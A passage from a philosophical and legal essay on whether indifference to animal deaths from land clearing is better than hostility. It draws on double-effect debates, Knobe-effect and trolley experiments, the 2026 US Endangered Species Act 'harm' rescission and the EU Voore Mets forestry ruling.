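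The political scientist Neta Crawford makes a similar point about civilian deaths in war. She calls some of them systemic, meaning that they follow predictably from an army's weapons, tactics and rules for opening fire, though nobody intends them. According to *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), she thinks people wrongly treat these deaths as accidental or natural, when different policies would change how many occur. She therefore holds military organisations responsible as well as individual soldiers. The deaths that officials can predict when they permit land clearing fit her description.

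When a harm recurs, precautions can also cost less per animal saved. Roads kill animals every year, and Mongabay's *The long and winding road to safe highways* (2026) reports that decades of research show that wildlife bridges and underpasses, combined with fences, prevent deadly collisions. Suppose a crossing costs $5 million and saves 500 animals a year. That is $10,000 per animal over one year, but $200 over 50 years. A road agency that treats each dead deer as a separate accident won't make that calculation. There is also a financial reason to build crossings, since Mongabay puts the yearly cost of crashes with large animals in the United States at more than $10 billion.

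Some precautions, however, are just as demanding each time, as in Walzer's examples. The Allies could send commandos once to Vemork, but not against every factory in occupied Europe. A firm can reasonably refuse a precaution it could afford only once, but that doesn't justify refusing one that gets cheaper with use.

### Making amends

Meeting all these conditions makes it permissible to cause the harm, but Gould points out in *Rethinking Intention and Double Effect* that the person who caused it is still responsible. He writes that even strict followers of Aquinas agree, and that "even permissible injuries call for reparation".

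When the victims of a dam are human, people already accept that they are owed compensation even if the harm was a side effect. The World Commission on Dams, an international panel, estimated in 2000 that large dams had displaced between 40 and 80 million people, and found that many of them had received no compensation. The engineers had nothing against these people, but few would say that this cancelled what they were owed. Someone who burns down a neighbour's barn out of spite may deserve a harsher punishment than someone who does it through carelessness, but the neighbour loses the barn either way. If 200 people lived in a valley that a company planned to flood, the company would have to warn them, move them and provide homes and land as good as those they lost, however much it regretted the harm.

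The philosopher Clare Palmer argues that people who displace animals take on duties to them. She thinks people generally have no duty to help wild animals that live independently of them, even when the animals are starving or drowning. But people who harm animals or make them vulnerable acquire a duty to help, and taking an animal's habitat does both. On this view, the company owes help to the animals crowded on its new shoreline, though nobody has to feed gliders that a lightning fire has left hungry.

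It can be hard to say who has this duty once the company has sold the dam or gone out of business. The people who drink the water seem the next candidates, since they benefit from the displacement. Some philosophers who tie duties to relationships in this way also hold people responsible for what their ancestors did. On that view, almost everyone who lives on cleared land owes something to the animals around it.

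Repair works less well for animals than for people. A displaced family can use money to start again and can argue about the amount, while an animal needs the right kind of food and shelter within reach. Most of the valley's animals would also be dead. A dead farmer's children can inherit what the company owed him, but restoring another valley benefits different animals. Since most of what the company could do afterwards would come too late, it has a reason to spend more on preventing deaths when the victims are animals.

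Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka include repair in a wider theory, in which wild animals have a right to their territory much as nations do. People routinely impose risks on each other, as in road traffic. Most people accept this if the risk serves a real need, nobody adds to it through carelessness, and those who bear it share the benefits and are compensated if hurt. In *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013) hold that people owe wild animals fair risk sharing too. They also hold that people must avoid shifting the burdens of their activities onto the animals, compensate them for direct and indirect harm, and put right past injustices. They see these as duties of justice that the law should enforce, and want institutions to represent the animals in decisions that affect them.

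By these standards, roads are unfair to wildlife, because the animals bear much of the danger and get almost none of the benefit. Wildlife crossings would reduce the danger. Donaldson and Kymlicka also call for refuges to care for the many animals injured by human activity and infrastructure.

Donaldson and Kymlicka don't offer such terms to a company that wants new land. The political theorist Alasdair Cochrane would have people weigh animals' interest in staying where they are against human interests. Donaldson and Kymlicka think this is much too weak, because the people who want the land would do the weighing. They think animals need a right that outweighs the gains from expansion. The company would then have no right to take the valley, whatever its comparison of staged clearing with the quarry showed.

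### Would this stop people using land?

Critics can object that these duties would halt nearly all building and farming, because almost any use of land kills animals. Milburn and Van Goozen face the same objection about war. They imagine soldiers who have to kill an insurgent in a remote compound with no civilians. If the animals there count, the soldiers might have to go in on foot and risk their own lives instead of calling in an air strike. They would also need to know how many animals were there and what would hurt them, which armies don't currently investigate.

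Milburn and Van Goozen reply that armies could hire ecologists and train officers, and that an animal's death usually counts for much less than a person's. They add that the rules protecting civilians already forbid the methods that harm animals most, such as carpet-bombing and chemical weapons. Counting animals can also make military action easier to justify. In one of their cases, a state is gassing its own rural population, and intervening would do slightly more harm than good to people. Because the gas also kills large numbers of animals, intervening would do more good than harm once they are counted.

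Not all of these replies apply to clearing land. An ecologist can survey a building site much more easily than a battlefield, so ignorance is an even weaker excuse for a developer. But rules that protect people don't stop anyone from bulldozing a wood with nobody in it. Whether it is enough to reply that animals count for less depends on how much less they count.

Suppose a farmer ploughs a hectare of wild grassland, killing 20 animals, and then kills one more each year by farming it for 50 years. The crop earns $1,000 a year after costs, or $50,000 in all, and 70 animals die. If each animal is worth $200, the deaths cost $14,000 and the farmer can go ahead. Above about $714 per animal, or 1/14,000 of a person at the earlier rate, the deaths outweigh the profit. At 1/100 of a person, the weight given to a fish in the river example, the deaths would cost $7 million. The objection therefore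 holds only if the animals' weight is high. If people would go hungry without the crop, though, it is worth far more than its price.

Donaldson and Kymlicka accept much of what the critics fear. They would allow no new building, roads or mining on wild animals' territory, and no growth in the human population beyond what existing settlements can sustain. People would have to "live smarter and better on the sites we already occupy". These limits would stop the company's reservoir but not the farm down the road, so they are less drastic than ending land use. They would still be very hard on poor countries that have cleared little of their land, when richer countries cleared theirs long ago. A fair version would presumably have those richer countries pay.

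Other writers who want to protect wild animals doubt that sovereignty is the right idea. Papadopoulos (2022) points out that animals such as lions and owls have no kings or parliaments. Hooley (2022), in *Wild Animal Protectorates*, thinks the idea suits wild animals badly and hides what states must do to stop their own citizens from harming them. He would treat wild animals' territories as protectorates, modelled on existing human protected states. The company in case A would then answer to its own government for the animals it drowned, even if it had no wish to harm them.

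## Whether indifference is better than hostility

A government could hold the company responsible for the drowned animals without asking how its managers felt about them. Some philosophers think morality works the same way, and that an agent's intentions show what sort of agent it is and what it might do next but don't determine whether its act was permissible. If they are right, the company in case A can't excuse the flooding by saying that nobody wanted the animals dead, and hatred isn't what makes the killing in case D wrong.

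### Judging by results

Consequentialists hold that an act is right or wrong because of its results, or because of the results the agent could expect. They therefore rate the four valley cases about equally, but they can still explain why people care about intentions. Suppose one in ten of the animals can swim to the new shoreline. A manager who only wants the water kills 18,000 animals, while one who wants them dead also sends boats after the other 2,000. Intentions predict fairly well how much harm will follow, so people learn to fear bad ones. On this account, supporters of the doctrine of double effect mistake a useful warning sign for a basic principle.

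This won't persuade anyone who thinks it wrong to kill one patient and use his organs to save five, because that person already believes that results aren't all that matters. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, many criticisms of the doctrine don't depend on consequentialism or on doubting that intentions matter.

### The pilot who asks for advice

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may follow orders to bomb a town with a munitions factory and a children's hospital. A defender of the doctrine apparently has to reply that he may if he intends to destroy the factory, but not if he intends to kill the children. Thomson thought this a very strange answer. In her view, the pilot needs to know how much the factory matters, how many children are in the hospital and whether there is another way to stop the factory, and he doesn't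 need to examine his own intentions.

Thomson made the same point about doctors in *Physician-Assisted Suicide*. In the usual example, only a large dose of morphine can relieve a dying patient's pain, and the dose will also kill her. The doctrine permits a doctor to give it to relieve the pain but not to kill her. (According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, it is a mistake to think that opioids given for pain tend to hasten death, but the argument needs only one such case.) Thomson asked what happens if the only doctor available wants the patient dead, or is unsure of her own intention. The doctrine seems to forbid the injection, so the patient has to go on suffering because of the doctor's state of mind.

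The argument carries over to the dam, though case D isn't a clean test of it. The manager in D has the animals killed before the water arrives, and because this extra act benefits nobody, Thomson could condemn it without considering his feelings. A better test is a manager who only signs the same order to flood the valley as the manager in case A, but does so because he wants the animals dead. Suppose also that a town needs the water badly enough to justify the flooding. It would be odd if the town had to wait for a kinder manager, since the same animals would drown either way.

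Defenders of the doctrine have a partial answer. Intending something is different from feeling something, so a manager who loathes the animals can still sign the order for the sake of the water. The doctrine objects only if he is trying to bring about their deaths. The pilot's intentions are also less hidden than Thomson suggests, because they include where he will aim and whether he will still fly if the hospital moves the children out, and these plans are part of the raid he is asking about. But this answer works only where different intentions would lead to different conduct. If the two managers sign the same order and do nothing else, Thomson's objection still stands.

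### What an act means

In *Moral Dimensions* (2008), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon tried to explain why the doctrine of double effect appeals to people if it is false. He argued that they confuse two questions. Somebody deciding what to do asks whether the act is permissible, which for Scanlon depends on whether a principle that nobody could reasonably reject would allow it. Somebody judging the decision from outside may ask whether the person gave the right weight to the right things. A man who breaks a promise out of selfishness has decided badly, but his act is wrong because he promised, not because he was selfish.

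Scanlon therefore explains the two bombers' cases without appealing to their intentions. He argues that people at war may use force that will kill civilians only when they can expect a military advantage from it, such as the destruction of weapons. Frightening the surviving civilians doesn't count as a military advantage. The terror bomber's raid is wrong because it lacks this justification, whatever he intends.

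Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, describes the role that Scanlon's view leaves for intentions. They help to predict what an agent will do. They can also matter indirectly, as when a man pretends to care about a rich relative's health to get into the will, which is wrong because it is deceitful. Most importantly, they affect what Scanlon calls an act's meaning, which is what it signifies to other people that the agent was willing to act for the reason he did. In one of Scanlon's examples, a Mafioso pays for a meal only because he feels like showing off. Paying is permissible, since he owes the money, but he shows the restaurant owner no respect.

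In *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, the philosopher Allan Gibbard describes a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture only for the good publicity. Similarly, if a decent manager could have signed the flooding order, then on Scanlon's view the manager who signs it out of hatred does something permissible for an appalling reason.

### When the aim is part of the act

Lillehammer thinks some acts are wrong precisely because of their aim. Suppose someone tells your friends, in front of you, that the judges threw you out of a talent competition in disgust. The story is true, it would have come out anyway, and you would have admitted it if asked. The speaker tells it only to humiliate you. Scanlon could say that this shows the speaker is a bully, or that it breaks a more basic rule against exploiting people's weaknesses. Lillehammer replies that "deliberate humiliation" already explains what is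 wrong, and that we need no deeper explanation.

That seems right about humiliation, which would be a different act without the aim. It is less convincing about killing, because a drowned animal is dead whether or not anyone wanted it to die.

Lillehammer's other example is closer to case D. A bomber kills civilians just to exterminate them, not to win the war or as a side effect of hitting a target. Lillehammer thinks it reasonable to condemn this raid even if terror bombing and strategic bombing are morally equal. Scanlon can condemn it too if it contributes nothing to the war, because then it has no justification. But if it happens to destroy an important factory, he has to say that the raid was permissible even though the pilot is a monster. Many people will find that hard to accept when the victims are human, but easier when they are animals in a valley that was going to flood anyway.

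Scanlon also left intentions out because he thought that questions of permissibility apply only to what people can choose, and that nobody can choose what to see as a reason. The hostile manager can decide not to sign, but he can't stop hating the animals at will. Lillehammer answers that choosing a means also depends on judging that there is enough reason for it. If that exempted an agent's ends from moral rules, it would exempt the means too, and no act done as a means could be wrong.

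It also isn't clear that the doctrine's defenders are confusing the two questions. A pilot who bombs a factory without giving the children next door a thought decides far less carefully than a terror bomber who agonises for weeks and wrongly concludes that he must kill them to end the war. Defenders can still hold that only the second raid was impermissible in itself, so they can't simply be criticising people for deciding badly.

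Moschella defends the doctrine by appealing to how choices shape the person who makes them. Drawing on the Catholic philosopher Germain Grisez, she argues that someone who chooses to kill takes on the identity of a killer, even if he regrets it, while someone who accepts a death as a side effect need not. She adds that people fully control what they choose, whereas the effects of their acts partly depend on the world. Neither point helps the company in case A much. The deaths there are as certain as the reservoir, and a firm that drowns 20,000 animals every year without wanting to is surely also shaped by its choices, perhaps into one that no longer notices the deaths.

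### The act, the agent and the danger

The disagreement is easier to follow if one keeps apart three questions that people often run together:

- Was the act wrong?
- How bad is the agent?
- How dangerous is the agent?

In Case A, the company doesn't need the animals to die, but it isn't necessarily indifferent to them. One company might pay for a survey, move the animals it can catch and regret the deaths of the rest, while another might give the animals no weight at all. Both cause the deaths as a side effect, but only the second is indifferent. People who say that killing as a side effect isn't so bad may be picturing the first company and then excusing the second for the same reason.

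Whether the act in case A was wrong depends on whether the reservoir was worth the deaths and whether the company took enough care. An indifferent company may act permissibly by luck, if it happens to choose a site where few animals live. But it has no reason of its own to look for a quarry that would hold as much water, so it will often act wrongly. The poisoning in case D is more clearly wrong, since it achieves nothing that could justify it. When the hostile manager merely signs the ordinary order, the doctrine's defenders can still call his act wrong, while Thomson and Scanlon judge it exactly as they judge the indifferent manager's.

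I think the hostile manager is usually the worse agent, because he wants something bad to happen and the indifferent one doesn't, but the difference isn't always large. A man who hates these animals because they once ruined his farm may be kind to every other creature, while someone who gives no weight to any being's interests has a defect that affects everyone. The indifferent manager may also be more likely to improve. If he has never thought about the animals, showing him one may change his mind, whereas the hostile manager already knows that they suffer and is pleased about it.

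### How far each would go

How dangerous an agent is depends on what it would do in other circumstances, and even Scanlon accepts that intentions matter here. For example, suppose the hostile manager would pay $10 for each animal's death, the indifferent manager would pay nothing to cause or prevent one, and a concerned manager would pay up to $125 to prevent one. Each manager does whatever is worth most by these values.

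| Choice | Hostile | Indifferent | Concerned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood the valley, killing 20,000, for a profit of $100 million | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The same for a profit of $1 million | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same for a profit of $1 | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same at a loss of $100,000 | Yes | No | No |
| Hunt down 2,000 survivors at $5 each | Yes | No | No |

The hostile manager is at least as dangerous as the indifferent one in every row. He floods the valley at a loss because 20,000 deaths are worth $200,000 to him, and he goes after the survivors. The indifferent manager leaves survivors alone unless they burrow into the embankment or their fur would sell for a good price.

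But the indifferent manager behaves exactly like the hostile one whenever killing is a side effect of something profitable. He would drown 20 million animals for a dollar as readily as 20,000. The concerned manager gives up the $1 million project because he counts the deaths as a $2.5 million loss. In practice, indifference probably leads to far more wild animal deaths than hatred does. Very few people hate gliders, yet land clearing kills tens of millions of animals a year in two Australian states alone.

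A strictly indifferent agent wouldn't spend even a dollar to avoid harming weaker beings. It might stop by chance if stopping were free, but otherwise it would stop only if somebody else changed its incentives. A $2 fine would deter the indifferent manager from the $1 project and save the valley, while deterring the hostile manager would take a fine of more than $200,001. This advantage of dealing with indifference shrinks as the profit grows, because when the reservoir is worth $100 million, the hostile manager's extra $200,000 hardly matters. Even slight concern would protect the animals more than indifference does. A manager who valued each animal at $1 would give up as much as $20,000 to spare them all.

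Animals that escape the indifferent manager are safe until he wants the valley they fled to, while animals that escape the hostile manager have to keep hiding. If an indifferent agent's projects keep spreading, weaker beings eventually have nowhere to go, which is one reason warnings about AI don't depend on machines hating anyone.

### To count for nothing

Suppose 200 people live in the valley, and the company's plans list the concrete, the timber and the road repairs but don't mention them. Afterwards an engineer explains that it was nothing personal. The survivors might well find this worse than an admission of hatred, because an enemy at least regards them as people whose deaths matter to him, whereas the engineer has acted as though nobody lived there.

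Scanlon's account of meaning explains part of their complaint. He describes some discrimination as an insult because it expresses the view that someone is inferior, and an act that gives a person's life no weight expresses something similar. The engineer can insult them just by leaving them out, without having had any particular thought about them. This doesn't show that indifference is the greater wrong, because the hater also refuses to count his victims' interests as reasons to hold back, and then treats their suffering as a benefit. But the engineer can't answer the complaint by saying "I had nothing against you", because they are largely complaining about being left out.

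Animals probably can't have this complaint. Lillehammer imagines a victim so used to bullying that humiliation no longer upsets him, and thinks the victim may still have been wronged. But that victim can understand what the bully is doing, whereas a possum can't understand that a plan has left it out. For the animals, the only difference between the two managers is probably the level of danger, because only one manager will send out the boats.

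### The chairman who didn't care

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language*, tested how people judge indifferent agents by giving short stories to 78 people in a Manhattan park. In one version, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman says he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and wants only the profit. The programme goes ahead and harms the environment. In the other version, the programme helps the environment, and the chairman cares just as little about that.

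Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of those who read about the help said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe then tried a military version on 42 people. A lieutenant sends a squad to the top of a hill without caring what happens to the soldiers, and the move takes them either into the enemy's line of fire or out of it. In the harmful version, 77% said he had intentionally put them in the line of fire, while in the helpful one 70% said he had not intentionally taken them out of it. Across both experiments, participants gave the harmful agents an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

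Larger studies have found the same pattern. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018) repeated the chairman experiment with 7,982 people and got a somewhat bigger difference than Knobe had. *Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) ran it with a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany, where 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the help intentional.

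The pattern isn't universal. *Variations in judgments of intentional action and moral evaluation across eight cultures* (Robbins, Shepard and Rochat, 2017) found the reverse in Samoa, where people more often called the help intentional, and a weaker sign of the same reversal in Vanuatu. The decision-maker in those versions was a village High Chief, and the researchers think his status may have affected the answers. The groups were small, with 16 to 73 people each.

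One experiment comes very close to case A. Prochownik, Krebs and colleagues (2020), in *Not as Bad as Painted?*, used a story about the mayor of a beach town who approves a new highway connection to speed up traffic. An adviser has warned him about the animals in the construction zone, and he says he doesn't care at all about the environment. The work temporarily disturbs the animals in one version and kills them in the other. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the mayor had intentionally harmed the environment.

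| Participants in Germany | Animals disturbed | Animals killed |
|---|---|---|
| 80 people without legal training | 4.48 | 6.00 |
| 80 law students | 4.20 | 4.95 |

Most people without legal training evidently thought that an indifferent road builder intentionally harms the animals if they die. The law students agreed less strongly. Their ratings for the two versions were closer together when the researchers left out five students who thought that merely disturbing the animals did no harm.

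These answers don't necessarily contradict the doctrine, which says that the mayor doesn't intend the deaths. Some philosophers, including Bratman, hold that a person can do something intentionally without intending it, as when a runner wears out her shoes in a race, knowing that she will. The participants may have been using the broader word, "intentionally". Knobe later favoured the explanation that they were reacting to the chairman's attitude itself. People expect a chairman to be reluctant to harm the environment, so one who doesn't care seems to have gone along with the harm willingly. They also expect him to be at least a little glad to help it, so one who doesn't care gets no credit.

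The German data fit the idea that people blame indifference even when they don't judge the harm intentional. The 110 people who said that the chairman had *not* harmed the environment intentionally still gave him an average blame rating of 3.7, on a scale from 1 (none) to 6 (most severe). Some of that blame may be for the harm itself rather than for his indifference. But these experiments can't show how indifference compares with hostility, because none of them included a chairman who wanted the environment to suffer, or one who agreed to the harm with regret.

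### Trolleys in 42 countries

Other experiments test whether people judge harm as a means differently from harm as a side effect. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports how 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars, each judged three versions of the runaway trolley case.

| Version | How the one person dies | Share who would sacrifice him to save five |
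|---|---|---|
| Switch | The trolley moves to a side track and hits him | 81% |
| Loop | The trolley moves to a side track, where his body stops it before it can reach the five | 72% |
| Footbridge | Someone pushes him in front of the trolley, and his body stops it | 51% |

The percentages are averages of the country figures. The order was the same in all 42 countries.

Only part of the fall from 81% to 51% can be due to the difference between a side effect and a means. The 9-point drop between the switch and loop cases is the better measure of that difference, because neither case involves pushing anyone. Much of the further 21-point drop is probably due to the push. Even the 9-point drop is hard to interpret, because many people can't decide whether the man's death in the loop case is a means or a side effect.

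Klein and colleagues found a similar gap between two closely matched stories. In both, someone diverts a train onto a side track. In one story, a heavy object there stops the train and a man happens to be standing in front of it. In the other, the man is himself the heavy object. Diverting the train was acceptable to 64% of participants in the first story and 53% in the second, a gap of 11 points. The gap was 54 points in another pair of stories, where 71% accepted redirecting a train and 17% accepted pushing a man in front of it, but those stories differed in more than the man's role.

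Visitors to the website also chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of them were young, college-educated men. The share who accepted the sacrifice varied a good deal between countries. It was lower where people find it harder to make new friends and replace old ones. Awad and colleagues suggest this is because people tend to distrust those who would sacrifice one person for five, and being distrusted does more harm where new friends are hard to find.

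If that is why some people refuse the sacrifice, their answers are poor evidence that it is wrong. The study does show that the ranking of the three cases isn't a quirk of Western philosophers, and that a theory which treats all three alike has to explain away a very common reaction. It can't show that the reaction is correct, because people all over the world might share a mistake, as they share optical illusions. Knobe wrote that ordinary language isn't the final authority even on what counts as intentional.

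Thomson long thought that a bystander may turn the trolley towards the one person, but in 2008 she concluded that he may not. About four in five of the website's visitors disagree with her. A majority does little to settle the question, so anyone who wants to know who is right still has to look at her argument.

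## How wildlife law treats killing that was not aimed at

If the 20,000 animals in case A belonged to a protected species, whether the company broke the law by drowning them would depend on where the valley was. Since September 2026, the United States Fish and Wildlife Service has interpreted the law on endangered species as forbidding only killing that is aimed at the animals. European Union law treats a killing as deliberate even if the person only accepted that his work might cause it.

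### How "harm" came to include logging

The US Endangered Species Act of 1973 makes it illegal to "take" an animal of an endangered species. The Act defines "take" as to harass, harm, pursue, hunt, shoot, wound, kill, trap, capture or collect. Most of these verbs describe what hunters and trappers do, but "harm" could cover much more, and the Act doesn't define it.

In 1975 the Fish and Wildlife Service defined "harm" under the Endangered Species Act as any act that actually injured or killed wildlife, including serious damage to the environment that disrupted breeding, feeding or sheltering. People could read this as banning habitat damage that hurt no animal, so in 1981 the Service reworded it to cover habitat damage only if it actually killed or injured wildlife. The National Marine Fisheries Service, which shares responsibility for the Act, adopted a similar definition in 1999. These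 definitions came close to banning displacement, though only for species on the government's list. A logger could break the law by felling trees that listed birds fed in, if the birds died as a result.

The timber industry in the Pacific Northwest fought the definition because it kept loggers off some private land, according to OPB's *Environmental groups sue government to stop a big change* (2026). The dispute reached the Supreme Court in 1995 as *Babbitt v. Sweet Home Chapter of Communities for a Great Oregon*, and the government won. The Court relied on the Chevron doctrine, under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law, so it didn't decide whether the agency's reading was the best one.

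Justice Antonin Scalia dissented, joined by two colleagues. He wrote that to "take" a wild animal had always meant to kill or capture it. Since the other nine verbs fit that meaning, he thought "harm" should too, covering only acts aimed "immediately and intentionally" at a particular animal. He also pointed out that the Act bans possessing or selling illegally taken animals, which makes little sense for a bird that starved after loggers felled its forest. Finally, he noted that Congress had dealt with habitat elsewhere in the Act, by forbidding federal agencies to destroy habitat critical to a species and giving the government power to buy land.

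Scalia's last two points are good reasons to treat habitat loss separately from taking, but they do less to support the word "intentionally". A tree that falls on a nest kills the chicks as immediately as a shotgun would, whatever the logger intended. His phrase requires an act to be both direct and intended, but clearing land often kills animals directly without anyone intending it.

### The 2026 rule

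The Supreme Court abandoned the Chevron doctrine in 2024 and told judges to look for the best reading of a law rather than any reasonable one. On 14 July 2026, the two agencies published a final rule in the Federal Register, *Rescinding the Definition of “Harm” Under the Endangered Species Act*. The rule took effect on 14 September and deletes the definition of harm without replacing it. The agencies adopted Scalia's reasoning and concluded that the old definition had always been unlawful.

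The rule clearly ends the ban on private habitat damage that kills animals later, through hunger or failure to breed. It is much less clear on animals that die during the clearing itself. Suppose a logger fells a tree for its timber, knowing that endangered bats are roosting in it, and the fall crushes them. A note to the rule implies that he has taken the bats, because acts that "directly result in injury or death" still count. The agencies' answers to two public comments also describe taking as causing actual injury or death, without mentioning intention. But in answering other comments, including those on habitat loss, the agencies repeat Scalia's phrase and limit taking to acts aimed at a particular animal, which would exclude the logger's act.

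Readers of the rule disagreed about its effect. In July, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service (2026) announced that the law would still prohibit actions that directly injure or kill listed wildlife. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *New Endangered Species Act Rule Narrows "Harm" Definition, Prompting Legal Challenges* (2026), expected the rule to help developers only if their projects didn't injure or kill protected animals. Another firm, Holland & Hart, in *ESA "Harm" Rescission* (2026), warned that the agencies' reasoning would narrow the law well beyond habitat.

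The Service's director, Brian Nesvik, sent staff a memo on the day the rule took effect. *Trump Administration Directive Would Allow Killing of Endangered Wildlife* (2026), a press release from the Center for Biological Diversity, which is suing over the rule, quotes two of the memo's examples. In the first, felling a tree is not a take of the bats in it unless the logger's purpose is to kill or capture them. In the second, a ship that accidentally hits a whale has not taken it, because the ship's course "was not set against the whale". Fortozo's *DOJ defends rule rescinding ‘harm’ definition* (2026) reports that the memo applies this reasoning however serious the injury. Brown's *Trump administration says developers, loggers can kill endangered species* reports that the memo went much further than officials had told the public.

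The Service's current position is that the ban on taking does not prohibit clearing land in a way that crushes the animals on it, unless crushing them is the purpose. A court could still disagree, because "kill" remains one of the ten verbs that define "take" and the agencies' own note supports the logger's critics.

If the valley's animals were on the endangered list, this reading would allow case A and forbid cases B, C and D. It would also forbid the slow bait, since the company lays it for the animals.

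The memo's reading is less convincing when two managers sign the same flooding order, one for the water and one out of hatred. Under its test, only the hostile manager seems to break the law. Thomson's objection then becomes a practical problem for prosecutors, who would have to prove why the hostile manager signed, while he could always claim he signed for the water.

### Permission to kill incidentally

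In 1982, Congress created "incidental take" permits to allow for unintended killing. A permit holder may take protected animals if doing so is "incidental to, and not the purpose of", an otherwise lawful activity. Applicants must submit a conservation plan. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *ESA Harm Complaint* (2026), the project must minimise and mitigate its effects and must not appreciably reduce the species' chances of survival and recovery in the wild.

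These conditions make something like due care a legal requirement. Under the old definition, the company in case A would have had to say how many animals it expected to drown and what it would do about them. But the law protected the species, so the government could have let the company drown every animal in this valley if the species was thriving in ten others.

The permits are also the strongest evidence against Scalia's reading. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2026), 20 states and the District of Columbia argue that Congress would not have created permits for taking animals without aiming to if taking always required that aim. The agencies reply, borrowing from Scalia, that such permits are for cases like fishing, where a crew that nets unprotected salmon will unavoidably catch some endangered salmon as well.

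That answer leaves a use for the permits, but it fits poorly with the rest of the rule. The crew would be glad if every endangered salmon swam past the net, just as the logger would be glad if the bats flew off before the tree fell, and neither is aiming at the protected animals. The agencies can say that fishing is directed at animals and logging is not, but that is a different test from whether someone aimed at a particular animal. Elsewhere in the rule, they state that they can still issue incidental take permits where someone's conduct is "intentionally directed against a particular animal or animals". Read literally, this would offer permits for unintended killing only to people who intentionally act against an animal.

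The agencies estimate that dropping the old definition will save $361 million or $521 million a year, depending on the discount rate, mostly because developers will spend less on planning, negotiating and carrying out conservation measures. According to Fortozo, agricultural groups had long complained that the definition interfered with everyday work such as managing grazing and repairing ranch infrastructure.

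The change will hurt people who restore habitat to offset damage by developers. They told the agencies that about $483 million had already gone into species habitat, and that the proposal had held up another $300 million of planned investment. The agencies gave these losses little or no weight because they believed unlawful regulation had created the demand for this work.

Some protection for habitat remains. Federal agencies still cannot approve or fund projects that are likely to destroy critical habitat, so a dam that needs a federal licence must meet that standard. State laws still apply, and the agencies' existing permits stay valid. The biggest gap is on private land where no federal agency is involved, such as a ranch whose owner wants to plough it.

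### The cases in court

Opponents began suing on the day the agencies published the rule. Conservation groups filed cases in Seattle and California, and the Puyallup Tribe of Washington State filed its own. *Puyallup v. NMFS Complaint* (2026) relies on a nineteenth-century treaty that reserved the tribe's fishing rights. Several of the species the tribe has a right to catch are now on the endangered list, largely because of damage to their habitat. When tribes raised this point during the public consultation, the agencies replied that the requirements of the Act are separate from treaty rights. For the tribe, though, a side effect on fish also means losing food and income from fish it has a legal claim to.

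The states and the District of Columbia sued on 9 September. On 7 October the Justice Department asked judges in California and South Carolina to decide four of the cases in the government's favour without a trial. Its lawyers argued that "harm" describes only one way of taking an animal, so a person who harms an animal without taking it commits no offence. As of mid-October, no court had ruled on the rule's legality.

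The government has also narrowed protection for birds that aren't endangered. Mondaq's *US Fish and Wildlife Service Proposes to Rescind the Regulatory Definition* reports that in April 2025 the Interior Department's acting solicitor reinstated a legal opinion concluding that the Migratory Bird Treaty Act does not prohibit accidental or incidental killing.

### Chaffinches in an Estonian forest

The EU's Birds Directive requires member states to ban the "deliberate" killing of any wild bird native to the EU, including common species, and the "deliberate" destruction of their nests and eggs. The Habitats Directive requires a similar ban for a list of other species. If "deliberate" meant only "on purpose", these bans would not apply to loggers who kill animals or destroy nests as a side effect of felling trees.

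Since the early 2000s, the Court of Justice of the European Union has held that to show a killing was deliberate, the authorities must prove that the person intended it or at least accepted that it might happen. In 2006 the European Commission lost a case against Spain over snares that hunters had permission to set for foxes, because it hadn't established that otters, the protected animals at issue, lived in the area.

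In *OÜ Voore Mets and AS Lemeks Põlva v Keskkonnaamet* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union applied this test to ordinary forestry. In the spring of 2021, the company Voore Mets was clear-cutting a forest in eastern Estonia, felling nearly all the trees. Another company, Lemeks Põlva, planned to clear-cut four plots and thin a fifth. Estonia's Environmental Board stopped both companies, at first for a few days.

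The Board based those first orders on research showing that every forest has at least one pair of breeding birds per hectare. Inspectors then visited both sites. In the Voore Mets forest they identified wood warblers, wrens, blackbirds, song thrushes and chaffinches by song or appearance, and thought five other species were probably nesting there too. At the other site they confirmed nests of the great spotted woodpecker and the chaffinch. The Board extended the bans to 31 July for one company and 15 July for the other.

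Both companies went to court. Voore Mets sought compensation and lost twice. Lemeks Põlva at first won in part because the Board hadn't considered whether stopping all felling for about six weeks was proportionate to the number of birds, but it lost on appeal. Estonia's Supreme Court then asked the European court for guidance. It doubted that one pair per hectare was enough to show that a logger had accepted the birds' deaths. It also asked how the law would apply if there were about ten pairs per hectare, none known to belong to a species with an unfavourable conservation status.

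The European court ruled on 1 August 2025 that felling in the breeding season at that density implies accepting that birds may die or lose their nests. The ban therefore applies to both clear-cutting and partial felling, and it covers common birds as well as rare ones. The authorities may estimate the density without counting every nest, using the type and age of the forest and the birds that inspectors identify on a visit.

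Ten pairs per hectare is 20 adult birds per hectare, the same density as in the valley. If the valley's animals were nesting birds, European law would treat the company in case A as killing them deliberately.

This approach also addresses a weakness in the philosophers' tests, which can favour people who avoid finding out what they will kill. A logger who never surveys his forest can't easily claim he expected no birds if the Board can infer from the age of the trees that birds live there.

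The rule for disturbance is more lenient. Scaring birds without killing them or destroying their nests is illegal only if it would significantly affect the aim of keeping their populations at a satisfactory level. The Estonian court asked whether the same condition applies to killing, at least when killing wasn't the purpose. The European court said no, because the directive attaches that condition only to disturbance, so a logger who destroys 100 chaffinch nests can't defend himself by showing that Estonia has plenty of chaffinches.

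### Hunters and loggers

Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advises the judges before they rule, objected that the strict reading has an odd result. The directive allows people to hunt certain birds, so hunting can be legal where the law forbids others to accept the same birds' deaths as a by-product. For example, inspectors found the song thrush in the Voore Mets forest, and hunters legally shoot it in several southern European countries.

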